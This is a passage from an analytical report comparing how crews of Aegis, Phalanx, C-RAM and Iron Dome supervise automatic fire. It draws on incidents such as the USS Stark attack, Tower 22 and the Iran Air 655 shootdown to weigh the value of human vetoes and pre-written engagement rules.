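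A Patriot battery had two operators and a communications soldier. A ship has more people on watch, so it is more likely that one of them will have the one piece of evidence that contradicts the display, such as a radio call from a returning pilot. But that person has to get the evidence to the tactical action officer before the ship fires.

Navies have also long delegated this kind of decision to subordinates. The Australian Army Research Centre describes "command by veto", which allied navies usually call command by negation. An officer gives a subordinate authority within set limits and stays present while the subordinate uses it. If the captain says nothing, the subordinate's decision stands, much as an automatic shot goes ahead if the operator doesn't intervene, except that the subordinate's decision was made by a person.

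### Rules written before the voyage

Aegis crews control the system with "doctrine statements", rules that set automatic actions for tracks that meet certain conditions. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that these rules govern the radar as well as the decision and weapons computers. Montgomery describes them as if-then statements. The conditions can cover a track's position, height, course, speed, identity and IFF reply, and how close it will pass to the ship.

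Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, explained to Scharre how a ship gets its rules. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the planned missions and the threats in the region, then drafts statements for the captain to approve. Some are for when the crew has time to examine each target. Others are for saturation attacks, and the crew can group these so that one button activates them all.

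For example, under a hypothetical rule, Aegis would engage any air track that has neither a friendly identity nor a valid IFF reply, is within 30 kilometres, is flying below 300 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship.

| Condition | Cruise missile | Returning fighter, dead transponder |
|---|---|---|
| No friendly identity or IFF reply | Met | Met |
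| Within 30 km | 25 km: met | 25 km: met |
| Below 300 m | 20 m: met | 3,000 m: not met |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 280 m/s: met | 175 m/s: not met |
| Passes within 2 km | 0.5 km: met | 8 km: not met |
| Result | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |

The missile is about 90 seconds from the ship. The fighter has the same fault that the Tornado probably had, but each of three other conditions is enough to keep the rule from applying to it. The captain could still order a shot at the fighter, even though no rule covers it.

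### Four settings and a key

What Aegis does with a track that meets a rule depends on the setting chosen for that rule. Scharre describes four:

| Setting | What the computer does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track; sailors prepare the shot | No shot |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | No shot |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires | The ship fires, if its weapons are enabled |

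Only Auto-Special is automatic in the sense used for Patriot. Despite its name, Auto SM still needs a person to act before firing. A ship can use several settings at once, for example Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, so the captain can reserve automatic fire for the targets that leave the least time to respond. An officer then has to remember which setting applies to which kind of track.

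Only the captain may activate doctrine statements. The captain can delegate this to the tactical action officer, but must do so in written orders. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no statements active, as long as they were tested and ready.

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a separate hardware control. Someone has to insert a key and turn it from red to green before any of the ship's weapons can fire. When the switch is at red or the key is removed, no voltage can reach the launchers, regardless of any software command. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide, describes a similar precaution in which a commander could allow automatic engagement, but sailors still had to act before anything could fire.

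Galluch's sailors demonstrated each setting for Scharre in a simulator. In manual, they went from target to launch in well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. For Auto-Special, they activated the rule but left the key at red. When Galluch ordered the key turned to green, the system fired within a few seconds, and the tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. In a last run, they destroyed their own missile in flight.

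Scharre concluded that the sailors did not trust the automation, and that their distrust was intended. But the arrangement is almost the same as the one that failed at Echo Battery. In both, a computer was ready to fire by itself and a person was holding back the launchers. At Dahlgren everyone knew that turning the key would cause a shot, while the Patriot director thought the order to ready the launchers would only prepare for one. The switch is a good safeguard if the crew knows which rules are active, but a crew that has forgotten them could repeat the Patriot mistake.

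The demonstration also had only one target at a time. Auto-Special is meant for saturation attacks, in which an officer could hardly turn the key for each missile and would presumably leave it at green. Montgomery argues that the key turns Aegis from a system that people supervise into one that needs their permission. That is true only while the key stays at red between shots, because a ship with the key left at green fires unless somebody intervenes.

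Montgomery also thinks this caution could sink a ship. The paper opens with a fictional scenario in which a destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with its key off and Aegis set to require permission to fire. When the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away.

### When the rule is wrong

Doctrine statements let people make much of the decision to fire before an attack, when they have time to argue about it. But they must then decide about tracks they have not seen. A bad rule also affects more than an operator's misjudgment of a single aircraft, because it applies to every track that meets its conditions until somebody switches it off.

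Widening a rule to cover a new threat can make it cover friendly aircraft too. The hypothetical rule misses slow attack drones. Suppose the board lowers the minimum speed from 250 to 40 metres per second to include them. A friendly helicopter with a dead transponder, returning to the ship at 60 metres per second and a height of 150 metres, now meets every condition unless someone has already marked it as friendly. An active-duty officer described the same difficulty to Ziezulewicz, saying that a ballistic missile from Yemen is easy to recognise but drones "just act like airplanes".

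The crew does not need automatic fire against a drone flying at 60 metres per second, which takes more than eight minutes to cover 30 kilometres. The board could therefore use Semi-Auto for slow tracks and keep Auto-Special for fast ones, but this works only if the radar detects the drone far enough out.

Rules that are sound on their own can also be dangerous in combination. One rule might label as hostile any silent track coming from an enemy coast, and another might engage any hostile track within 40 kilometres. With both active, the ship would fire on a friendly aircraft returning from a raid with a dead transponder. A set of 20 rules has 190 possible pairs, and larger groups can also interact. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that many of their doubts about automatic operation came from not understanding how the rules interact.

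Crews therefore test their rules when a ship reaches its operating area. They activate the rules with the key at red and see whether ordinary traffic would make the system fire. Such a test could plausibly have exposed Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles before the war, if enough jets had descended towards a battery with its launchers off. Patriot crews did see false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, but the Army had no comparable routine for using them to revise the criteria. A test in peaceful traffic is also limited, because it includes no damaged aircraft, jamming or pilots dodging missiles.

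How long a rule stays active matters as much as how good it is. Suppose 100 friendly flights a day pass near a ship, and one in 500 would match a faulty rule's criteria for firing. If the rule is always active, the ship will fire on a friendly aircraft about once every five days. If the captain activates it for only half an hour a day, this will happen on average once every 240 days. The real gain would be smaller, because captains activate such rules during attacks, when friendly fighters are likely to be in the air.

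A last-second veto can still help if the person using it has information that the rule leaves out, as a sailor talking to the helicopter's pilot does. A tactical action officer who only rereads the same height, speed and missing IFF reply will probably reach the same result as the computer.

Bode and Watts go further and consider control at the moment of use decisive, because they doubt that earlier decisions can make up for an operator who cannot question the target. Their view fits the case of the helicopter, which no board foresaw, better than that of a supersonic missile, where the operator has almost no time to decide and the board had months.

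The veto also has a use that needs less time. After shooting down a friendly aircraft, a crew can turn the key to red before the rule selects a second one. Scharre compares the human supervisor to a circuit breaker for this reason. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he contrasts Aegis and Patriot, where people can take back control at once, with a ship that fights after everyone has left it.

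ARI, a policy group in Washington, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. An operator could turn a key in that time but could not find out much about a track. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Aegis when defending its own ship.

### The Red Sea and the war with Iran

From October 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea, giving Aegis crews far more combat than they had seen before. Defense One (2025) reports 170 attacks on US warships in 15 months. In a CBS interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying in the same interview that such a missile hits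 about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down.

At that speed a missile covers about 62 miles in 75 seconds. According to the CBS report, some of the missiles could reach targets about 300 miles away, a flight of six minutes. So Cooper's figure seems to describe a ship close to the coast, and ships farther out may have had longer.

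Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney gave a similar figure, saying an engagement took 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to confirm that the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure no sailor was on deck.

These times do not show that the ships fired automatically. Galluch's sailors needed less than half a minute in Semi-Auto, and a crew expecting an attack could be faster. Robertson would not discuss in detail which weapons his ship had used, and public accounts do not establish how often any ship in the Red Sea activated Auto-Special. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* reports that in June 2025 a missile from USS Thomas Hudner destroyed a drone less than a mile away, revealing another behind it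 that was too close for missiles. The ship's "combat management system decided" to use the deck gun, which hit the drone a few hundred feet out. That phrase hints at a large role for the computer, though it may have chosen only the weapon, with a sailor approving the shot.

There is better evidence that crews changed their settings in response to the fighting. Cooper said USS Stockdale used analysis from a base in San Diego to adjust its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it came under attack.

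Aegis crews on watch faced a different strain from Patriot crews, who waited a long time for a rare target. Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in a deployment of almost eight months, or about once every four or five days. But the attacks were irregular, and Robertson recalled days with no activity and one day with 19 threats. An officer told Ziezulewicz that crews were under high stress throughout their time in the Red Sea.

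A former destroyer captain was more worried that sailors might one day delete a real missile's track out of habit. Sand and weather could produce false tracks that seemed to race towards the ship at 780 knots and then vanished, and sailors deleted many of them. Patriot crews made the opposite error in 2003, though both errors come from experience with a system that is often wrong.

The war with Iran in 2026 brought longer periods of combat. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reports that USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. spent 40 days in combat during a 10-month deployment and fought off scores of missiles and drones. On 7 May, US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026) reported that Iran had attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats, and that none was hit. *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (Oliverio,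 2026) reports that the war worsened the Navy's long-standing problems with its pace of deployments. *US troops, families adjust to new normal of Iran war* (Stewart, 2026) quotes a person who described "constant" alertness at "Level 10" as very stressful. Months of this probably affected people's judgement, but none of these accounts measures how many more mistakes tired crews made.

### Is the Navy's way safer?

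Scharre argues that the Navy used Aegis much more safely than the Army used Patriot in 2003. Patriot operators chose among a few modes whose logic designers had fixed years earlier, so the automation reflected the designers' intentions, whereas on an Aegis ship it reflects the captain's. The captain is also far more experienced. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three other Aegis ships, when he took command of USS Ramage. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

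The point about rules is persuasive because it addresses a known cause of the Tornado's loss. A board that had to ask which anti-radiation missiles Iraq possessed would probably have narrowed the criteria. But Scharre slightly exaggerates the difference between the machines. As McCarthy observed, the Patriot crew could have typed in narrower criteria by hand. Nobody had instructed them to, and the Army had no process for producing such an instruction.

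The comparison of experience is less fair because it sets a ship's captain against a battery's junior officer. With 9 to 15 seconds to decide, someone other than the captain may make the decision. Robertson said that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers. The rest of the watch may not have worked together for long either. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it was "a miracle" if the same team stayed together through every phase of pre-deployment training and then sailed.

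Hawley told Scharre that the Navy had spent a lot of money on learning to use Aegis better after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Army had a reason not to do the same, because Patriot commanders were evaluated on how many trained crews they kept ready, and harder training would have meant fewer crews passing. Filipoff criticises the Navy's own training in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, warning that scripted exercises can hide a decline in technical skill.

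Scharre also cites the Navy's record. As of 2018, it had had no similar accident in the nearly 30 years since Vincennes. This is weak evidence, because Aegis ships seldom had to fire at aircraft or missiles in those years. Bradley Martin, a retired naval officer, told Ziezulewicz that ships in the Red Sea had carried out far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50. He thought crews had mostly handled them correctly, but in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

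The Navy's good record is partly due to operating at sea. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* describes the risk of hitting bystanders as relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself. A destroyer alone in mid-ocean may have few friendly aircraft nearby, whereas the Patriot batteries of 2003 operated under some of the world's busiest skies. The advantage shrinks near a carrier, because friendly jets fly towards the ships whenever they return.

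Ding doubts that good practice on board is enough. He blames both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns partly on software that contractors developed with too little input from its users. He contrasts them with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the US Air Force used software that its developers kept revising with users. He finds that this collaboration reduced the risks.

Doctrine statements partly answer Ding's objection, because they let sailors change how Aegis behaves long after the contractor has delivered it. But sailors can use only the conditions that the software offers, and every rule depends on accurate tracks. The former destroyer captain said that when a drone and a friendly jet fly at the same bearing and range, the radar system or the sailors can swap their tracks. Aegis could then follow a well-written rule and still fire on the jet instead of the drone.

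## How C-RAM, Phalanx and Iron Dome crews supervise automatic fire

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can search for targets and fire by itself. It is often an Aegis ship's last weapon if the ship's missiles fail to stop an attacker. The US Army uses a land version in its C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs aimed at its bases. Israel's Iron Dome uses guided interceptors to protect towns from rockets. Crews of all three often have less time than the Patriot crews had in 2003, yet there seems to be no public record of any of these systems killing the crew of a friendly aircraft.

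### Phalanx at sea

Integrated Publishing's *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes Phalanx as the final defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The gun's own radar searches, the computer picks out a track that looks like a threat, the radar locks on and the gun fires. The radar also follows the outgoing bullets, so the computer can correct the aim during a burst. The computer then assesses whether the gun has destroyed the target.

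In automatic mode, the computer runs this cycle by itself. In manual mode, according to Integrated Publishing, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. Manual mode is therefore close to Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships and weapons, describes guns like Phalanx as a defence against threats seconds from impact, with responses faster than a person's. A cruise missile flying at 280 metres per second would take about seven seconds to cover the last 2 kilometres to the ship. If the gun can hit it throughout that distance, an early version firing 50 rounds a second could fire about 350 rounds. An operator who takes two seconds to act on a recommendation gives up 100 of them, and the same delay in stopping a mistaken burst lets 100 rounds go. National Security Journal reports a combat case at about this range,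 in which the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to destroy a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a nautical mile.

Crews can therefore do most to prevent a bad shot before the gun fires, by choosing its mode and keeping friendly forces out of its range. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a 1991 Gulf War accident involving a Phalanx in fully automatic mode on a US frigate. The gun, on USS Jarrett, fired at chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released to decoy a missile, and some rounds hit the Missouri. An operator who checked only the target could have missed the danger to the ship in the line of fire.

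On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri used its Phalanx to shoot down a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* names the crew as Lieutenant Commander William Royster and Lieutenant Keith Douglas. The sky was clear, so poor visibility does not explain the mistake. The burst set the engines on fire, and both men ejected and were picked up by a boat from the Yugiri. The gun's best safeguard is keeping friendly aircraft out of its range, and the exercise removed that safeguard by having one tow a target within range.

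### Guns on bases in Iraq and Afghanistan

Insurgents' rockets and mortar bombs gave soldiers in Iraq only seconds to take cover. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a Pentagon test summary, dates the first warning equipment there to February 2005 and the first gun to that May. It rates the system very effective in reducing casualties. The Army later took the guns to Afghanistan. The U.S. Army's *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank* describes a test firing there in July 2013.

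According to a 2012 weapons handbook on the Federation of American Scientists website, C-RAM uses separate radars to detect the projectile, a command network to pass on the track, loudspeakers to warn the base and a gun to intercept. Bullets that miss blow up at a set height, which protects people on the ground.

Brabenec (2009), in *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*, describes three checks before the gun fires. The target must be inside a defined threat zone. Soldiers in an engagement operations cell, who oversee the airspace around the base, must approve the shot. The sailors operating the gun, as the "last sets of eyes", then check that the target is not a coalition aircraft.

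Official accounts disagree on how much a person has to approve. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) mentions one operator who certifies the target, while Brabenec says the cell approves and the sailors check. The Navy's training texts describe the same gun as able to complete an engagement alone. ARI lists Phalanx among weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Land crews could have stricter rules than ships, which would explain most of these differences. But neither Brabenec nor Kenney specifies whether one approval covers a single projectile, a whole salvo or a period of time.

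The difference matters in a salvo. Suppose mortar bombs arrive two seconds apart and the crew has 16 seconds to approve a shot at the first. If one person spends five seconds on each bomb, only the first four are approved in time. If a second person then spends another five seconds checking each one while the first person moves on to the next, only three are. A crew that has to approve every burst would have to work much faster or accept that some bombs will land. One approval for the whole salvo solves the problem, but then nobody separately checks an aircraft that flies into the zone halfway through.

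A slow check may also delay the warning and leave people less time to reach shelter, because in the sequence Kenney describes, the operator certifies the target before the alarm sounds. But Staff Sergeant Alberto Marcillo, an instructor Kenney interviewed, remembered the gun firing before the alarm during a 2007 attack in Iraq, though he had just woken up at the time.

Between attacks, C-RAM crews in Basra had little to do but watch the screens and look after the equipment. *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets* (Lawrence, 2009) reports that Private Dustin Clark had worked six months of quiet shifts before the system detected rockets one night in 2009. Clark tracked them within seconds and sounded the general alarm.

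This account does not necessarily contradict the laboratory research on vigilance, because the system beeped and Clark did not have to spot a faint signal. Clark's task was to warn people, and a mistaken warning only sends them to a shelter needlessly. A bored operator who must suddenly approve a burst of gunfire has a harder decision. The account also comes from the Army's own news service, which had little reason to write about an operator who reacted slowly.

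### How Iron Dome chooses which rockets to hit

Iron Dome entered service in April 2011. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) describes a battery as a radar with three or four launchers, each holding 20 interceptors. The computer predicts where a rocket will land, and the system lets it fall if it is heading for open ground. Patriot batteries did the same with six Iraqi missiles in 2003.

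Once its motor has burned out, an unguided rocket follows a curve that depends mostly on its speed, direction and height. Ignoring air resistance, the distance to its point of impact is

distance = v × (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

where v is its forward speed, u its upward speed, h its height and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A rocket 1,000 metres up, climbing at 200 metres per second and moving forward at 300, will land about 13.6 kilometres ahead, 45 seconds later. If the radar overestimates both speeds by 1 per cent, the prediction moves about 250 metres farther out, which could be the difference between a field and a street. A longer track reduces the error but takes time from the interception.

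This prediction saves interceptors, and having fewer in the air reduces the danger to friendly aircraft. It should also help tell rockets from aircraft, because an aircraft can turn or hold its height and so will not follow a rocket's curve for long.

A person still takes part in the decision to fire. After an incident in March 2018, the head of Israel's air defences, Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, said that his crew had "five seconds to decide" and that the battery commander had rightly chosen to intercept.

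### Gunfire, a fighter and drones

In that incident, late on Sunday 25 March, Iron Dome mistook machine-gun bullets from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza for rockets heading towards the community of Zikim. Ahronheim reports that the batteries launched 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, says about 20. Residents' videos showed close to a dozen, which fits the lower figure better, although they may not have caught every launch.

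Haimovich said there had been no human or technical error. The Israeli military had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest in Gaza, and the battery commander had acted on what the system showed. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reports an earlier case in which a battery near Ashkelon fired one interceptor at gunfire after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive.

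In 2018, five seconds was not enough for anyone to discover that the apparent rockets were bullets. ARI proposed five seconds as a minimum because an operator with less time can become a rubber stamp. "No error" is a fair description of the crew's conduct, but whoever raised the sensitivity had already made a false alarm more likely.

Given the firing threshold discussed earlier, the commander's choice was still reasonable. An interceptor costs about $50,000, and a rocket could have killed people in Zikim. According to The Jewish Press, Haimovich told reporters that cost plays no part in such decisions. But the launches set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross warns that people may take later sirens less seriously. Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions in response.

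Launching an interceptor by mistake is far more dangerous when friendly aircraft are nearby. In May 2021, during fighting with Hamas, an Iron Dome battery fired at an Israeli F-15. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the crew noticed the mistake seconds before impact and ordered the interceptor to self-destruct. Shrapnel damaged the fuselage, but the pilots did not know until they landed.

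The crew did what a US Army board later thought the Patriot director should have done for Lieutenant White, and showed that a veto after launch can work. The shrapnel suggests they had very little time to spare. Israel Hayom does not report what alerted them, which would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to repeat the rescue.

During the same conflict, Iron Dome shot down an Israeli Skylark, a small surveillance drone, as the military later confirmed (The War Zone, *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones*). The Jewish Press (2021) reports that the operators had identified the drone as hostile and chose to fire, and that a preliminary investigation found they had followed protocol. The drone belonged to an artillery unit that had not coordinated the flight with the air force and did not answer a query about it. As with the Tornado, a crew following its rules took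 a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, but here the friendly unit could have prevented the loss by answering.

Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome’s new nemesis* (2024), a reprint from the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, describes a later case in which an Iron Dome interceptor destroyed another Skylark near Shlomi, on the Lebanese border. Senior officers told Calcalist that air defences had already misidentified and shot down several of the unit's drones and some migrating cranes. One officer said, "when there is doubt, we launch Iron Dome interceptors".

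Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, a US Marine officer, said that 40 per cent of the drones Israel had brought down were its own (Trevithick 2024, *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones*). He gave no period or place, and the figure includes drones brought down by weapons other than Iron Dome, so it is poor evidence about any one crew. But it is consistent with Calcalist's report that such mistakes were common.

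### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was then at war with Iran and close to being an American ally. The attack killed 37 sailors, and Stark's Phalanx gun never fired.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released the report with parts blacked out. Stark's crew had the Mirage on radar from 20:58. At 21:03 a sailor asked permission to warn the pilot by radio, and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, answered, "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The Mirage fired its first missile at about 21:07, and it hit at about 21:09.

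The ship had several ways to defend itself:

| Defence | Condition during the attack |
|---|---|
| Phalanx | On standby, its operator away |
| Standard missiles and the larger gun | No order to use them |
| Chaff launchers | Armed seconds before the first hit, not fired |
| Fire-control radar | Locked on to the aircraft only in the last minute |
| Audible missile alarm | Switched off |

According to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the sailor at the console had silenced the alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. As a result, he also missed a real warning. A lookout saw a missile coming, but the report never reached Moncrief.

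Captain Glenn Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) thought he would have been derelict not to. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 attack missions against shipping in nine months without hitting an American warship, so Brindel had good reason to expect the one approaching his ship to pass by too.

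But his explanation does not account for the investigators' finding that Phalanx stayed on standby throughout the attack. In manual mode it could at least have recommended a shot. The operator who would have acted on the recommendation had left for the toilet at about 20:50 with a colleague's permission, and no one had told Moncrief or the other officer on watch. The officers also disagreed about how ready the ship was. Brindel believed it was at condition Yellow, but Moncrief and the weapons control officer believed it was at White, so the weapons control officer had not set up his console to fight. Like the Patriot director in 2003, Brindel was relying on a setting that was not in force.

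It is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the ship had also turned broadside to the attack. Stark held its course, and the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone. A badly connected wire had been making Phalanx fail one of its tests intermittently, and the crew had not done the gun's pre-action calibration since 22 March. Sailors wrongly thought they could fire the gun for calibration only in approved gunnery areas.

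Brindel's fear of automatic mode also seems somewhat exaggerated for that evening. The crew expected the Mirage to pass about four nautical miles away, far beyond the 2-kilometre reach assumed earlier for the gun. Helicopters and other aircraft close to the ship were a more realistic worry. He could have addressed it by having the crew switch to automatic only once an aircraft turned towards the ship. The Mirage turned about four minutes before the first hit, although someone would have had to notice.

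Three days before the attack on Stark, a Mirage approached another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, whose crew prepared to defend it without shooting the aircraft down. They asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile and armed the chaff launchers. The aircraft never turned towards Coontz. The Los Angeles Times article *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that an admiral reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, who both then left the Navy.

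### Tower 22, 2024

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Army's investigation found that the attack was probably preventable, according to a Washington Post account carried by Stars and Stripes (2025).

About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received a report that militias were discussing a drone strike, and its second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". At 05:30 the team was watching an American drone come in to land. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and it exploded four minutes later.

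The investigation into the attack that killed three soldiers suggests that the friendly drone distracted the crew. The surveillance camera was following that drone, and soldiers said that watching it land might have kept them from examining the other object. They remembered seeing only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The radar could not identify an object as a drone. FLYING's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers* reflects early reports that the crew had instead confused the two drones.

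Lapsed vigilance explains little about the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, but it fits this case much better. The night crew worked 12-hour shifts, and investigators found "cumulative exhaustion". An enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge, and the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. The Army later cut the shift to eight hours and assigned more leaders to the base.

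Even an alert crew could not have shot the drone down. The investigation found that the base's only defences against drones were electronic systems that disable them or disrupt their flight. The Intercept (2024) noted press reports that the base also had Coyote interceptors, but the Army had not confirmed this. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had refused the base an air defence system that could shoot down drones, because troops in the United States needed the only available one for training. Army Central had also refused the base a better radar.

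The crew at Tower 22 could still have tried the electronic defences and, most importantly, sounded the alarm. Like Clark in Basra, it did not need to be sure before sending people to shelter, and it had minutes to act rather than the seconds a C-RAM crew has. But people at Tower 22 first had to decide that a mark on the screen was worth worrying about, whereas the system at Basra alerted the operator to an attack.

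An automatic gun would have helped only if it could distinguish the attacking drone from the American one landing at about the same time. Investigators thought the militia might have timed its attack to coincide with the landing.

### Why Patriot's record looks worse

The short range of Phalanx and C-RAM helps protect friendly aircraft because the guns cover a small area that a jet crosses quickly. If a gun reaches 2 kilometres and a Patriot battery can hit an aircraft 26 kilometres away, roughly the reported distance in the Tornado case, the battery covers 169 times as much ground. A jet flying straight overhead at 250 metres per second would be within the gun's reach for 16 seconds and the battery's for about three and a half minutes. Iron Dome's interceptors fly much farther than bullets, so its crews depend more on identifying aircraft correctly.

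Many large bases defended by C-RAM guns have helicopters and transport aircraft coming and going. The controlled area is small, so a cell that knows the local traffic can protect these aircraft by keeping them out of the threat zone or withholding approval to fire. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a much larger area to watch and almost no contact with anyone who knew what was flying through it.

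The kind of target matters at least as much. A falling mortar bomb moves very differently from an aircraft, but a drone can change course and fly slowly, and ABC News' *Israel faces a fierce and evasive foe in Hezbollah's drones* reports that it can look like a bird to air defences. Many small drones are too light to carry an IFF transponder without losing flying time. Iron Dome began as a defence against rockets, and most of its known friendly-fire cases involve drones. This weakens the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' argument that such systems stay under control partly because they target munitions. Bode and Watts accept that air defence crews work within controlled settings but argue that their role has shrunk to passive supervision. The F-15 crew's rescue is a good counterexample to that claim, but it is a single case.

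Crews face growing pressure to fire at small, slow objects. DW's *Cheap attack drones break through Israel's Iron Dome* (2026) describes Hezbollah drones costing a few hundred euros and an unverified video of one hitting an Iron Dome battery.

Error rates are hard to compare because they depend on how often the enemy attacks. Patriot's two mistakes were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements in 2003. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and Patriot had destroyed them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 per cent. The Israeli military said it was intercepting thousands of missiles in May 2021, so its two known mistakes from that conflict are a tiny share of its engagements. Pruden's figure for drones alone, 40 per cent, would be more than twice Patriot's rate. Mistakes per friendly flight would be a fairer measure, but it requires full counts of both the mistakes and the flights.

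No such count is public. Calcalist reports that the Israeli military has not released data on the full extent of its mistaken shots in the north, and the press reported the F-15 incident about two months after the fighting. Accounts of C-RAM come largely from the Army, so the absence of near misses in them is weak evidence that none occurred. The loss of a crewed aircraft is hard to conceal, and the deaths of Main, Williams and White led to formal inquiries. But an army that shoots down its own small drone can usually replace it without publicly explaining the loss.

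## Mistaken shootdowns in which people made the decision

A lieutenant appears to have launched the interceptor that hit the Tornado, so a rule requiring a person to fire every shot would probably have changed nothing that night. On 2 April, when Echo Battery fired automatically, the rule would have left the decision to its operators, but they might still have approved the shot. Crews who made the decision themselves shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 and a US Navy jet in 2024.

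### Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz at the time. About seven minutes after take-off, while the plane was in a recognised civilian air corridor, Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

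The ship's computers had recorded what the radar measured. The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could therefore compare the actual flight with what sailors told the captain, Will Rogers, shortly before he fired:

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
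| IFF reply | Mode 3, used by civilian aircraft | Mode 2, taken as a sign of an Iranian F-14 fighter |

Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly, whereas Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado. The sailor who reported a Mode 2 reply had probably left an IFF device set to the range of the airport, where it could pick up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. After someone said "F-14", sailors reported that the aircraft was descending, but the recordings show no descent. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the sailors to distort the data without realising it. Later analysts suggested that the confusion arose because the computers had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an aircraft that was descending. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so sailors had to compare successive heights on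 a small screen.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly four times the one minute that the Ministry of Defence reported for the Tornado shootdown. In that time, his crew sent radio warnings, some on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it, and the flight had left 27 minutes late. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He told his headquarters that he intended to engage, and it agreed, provided that he warned the aircraft first.

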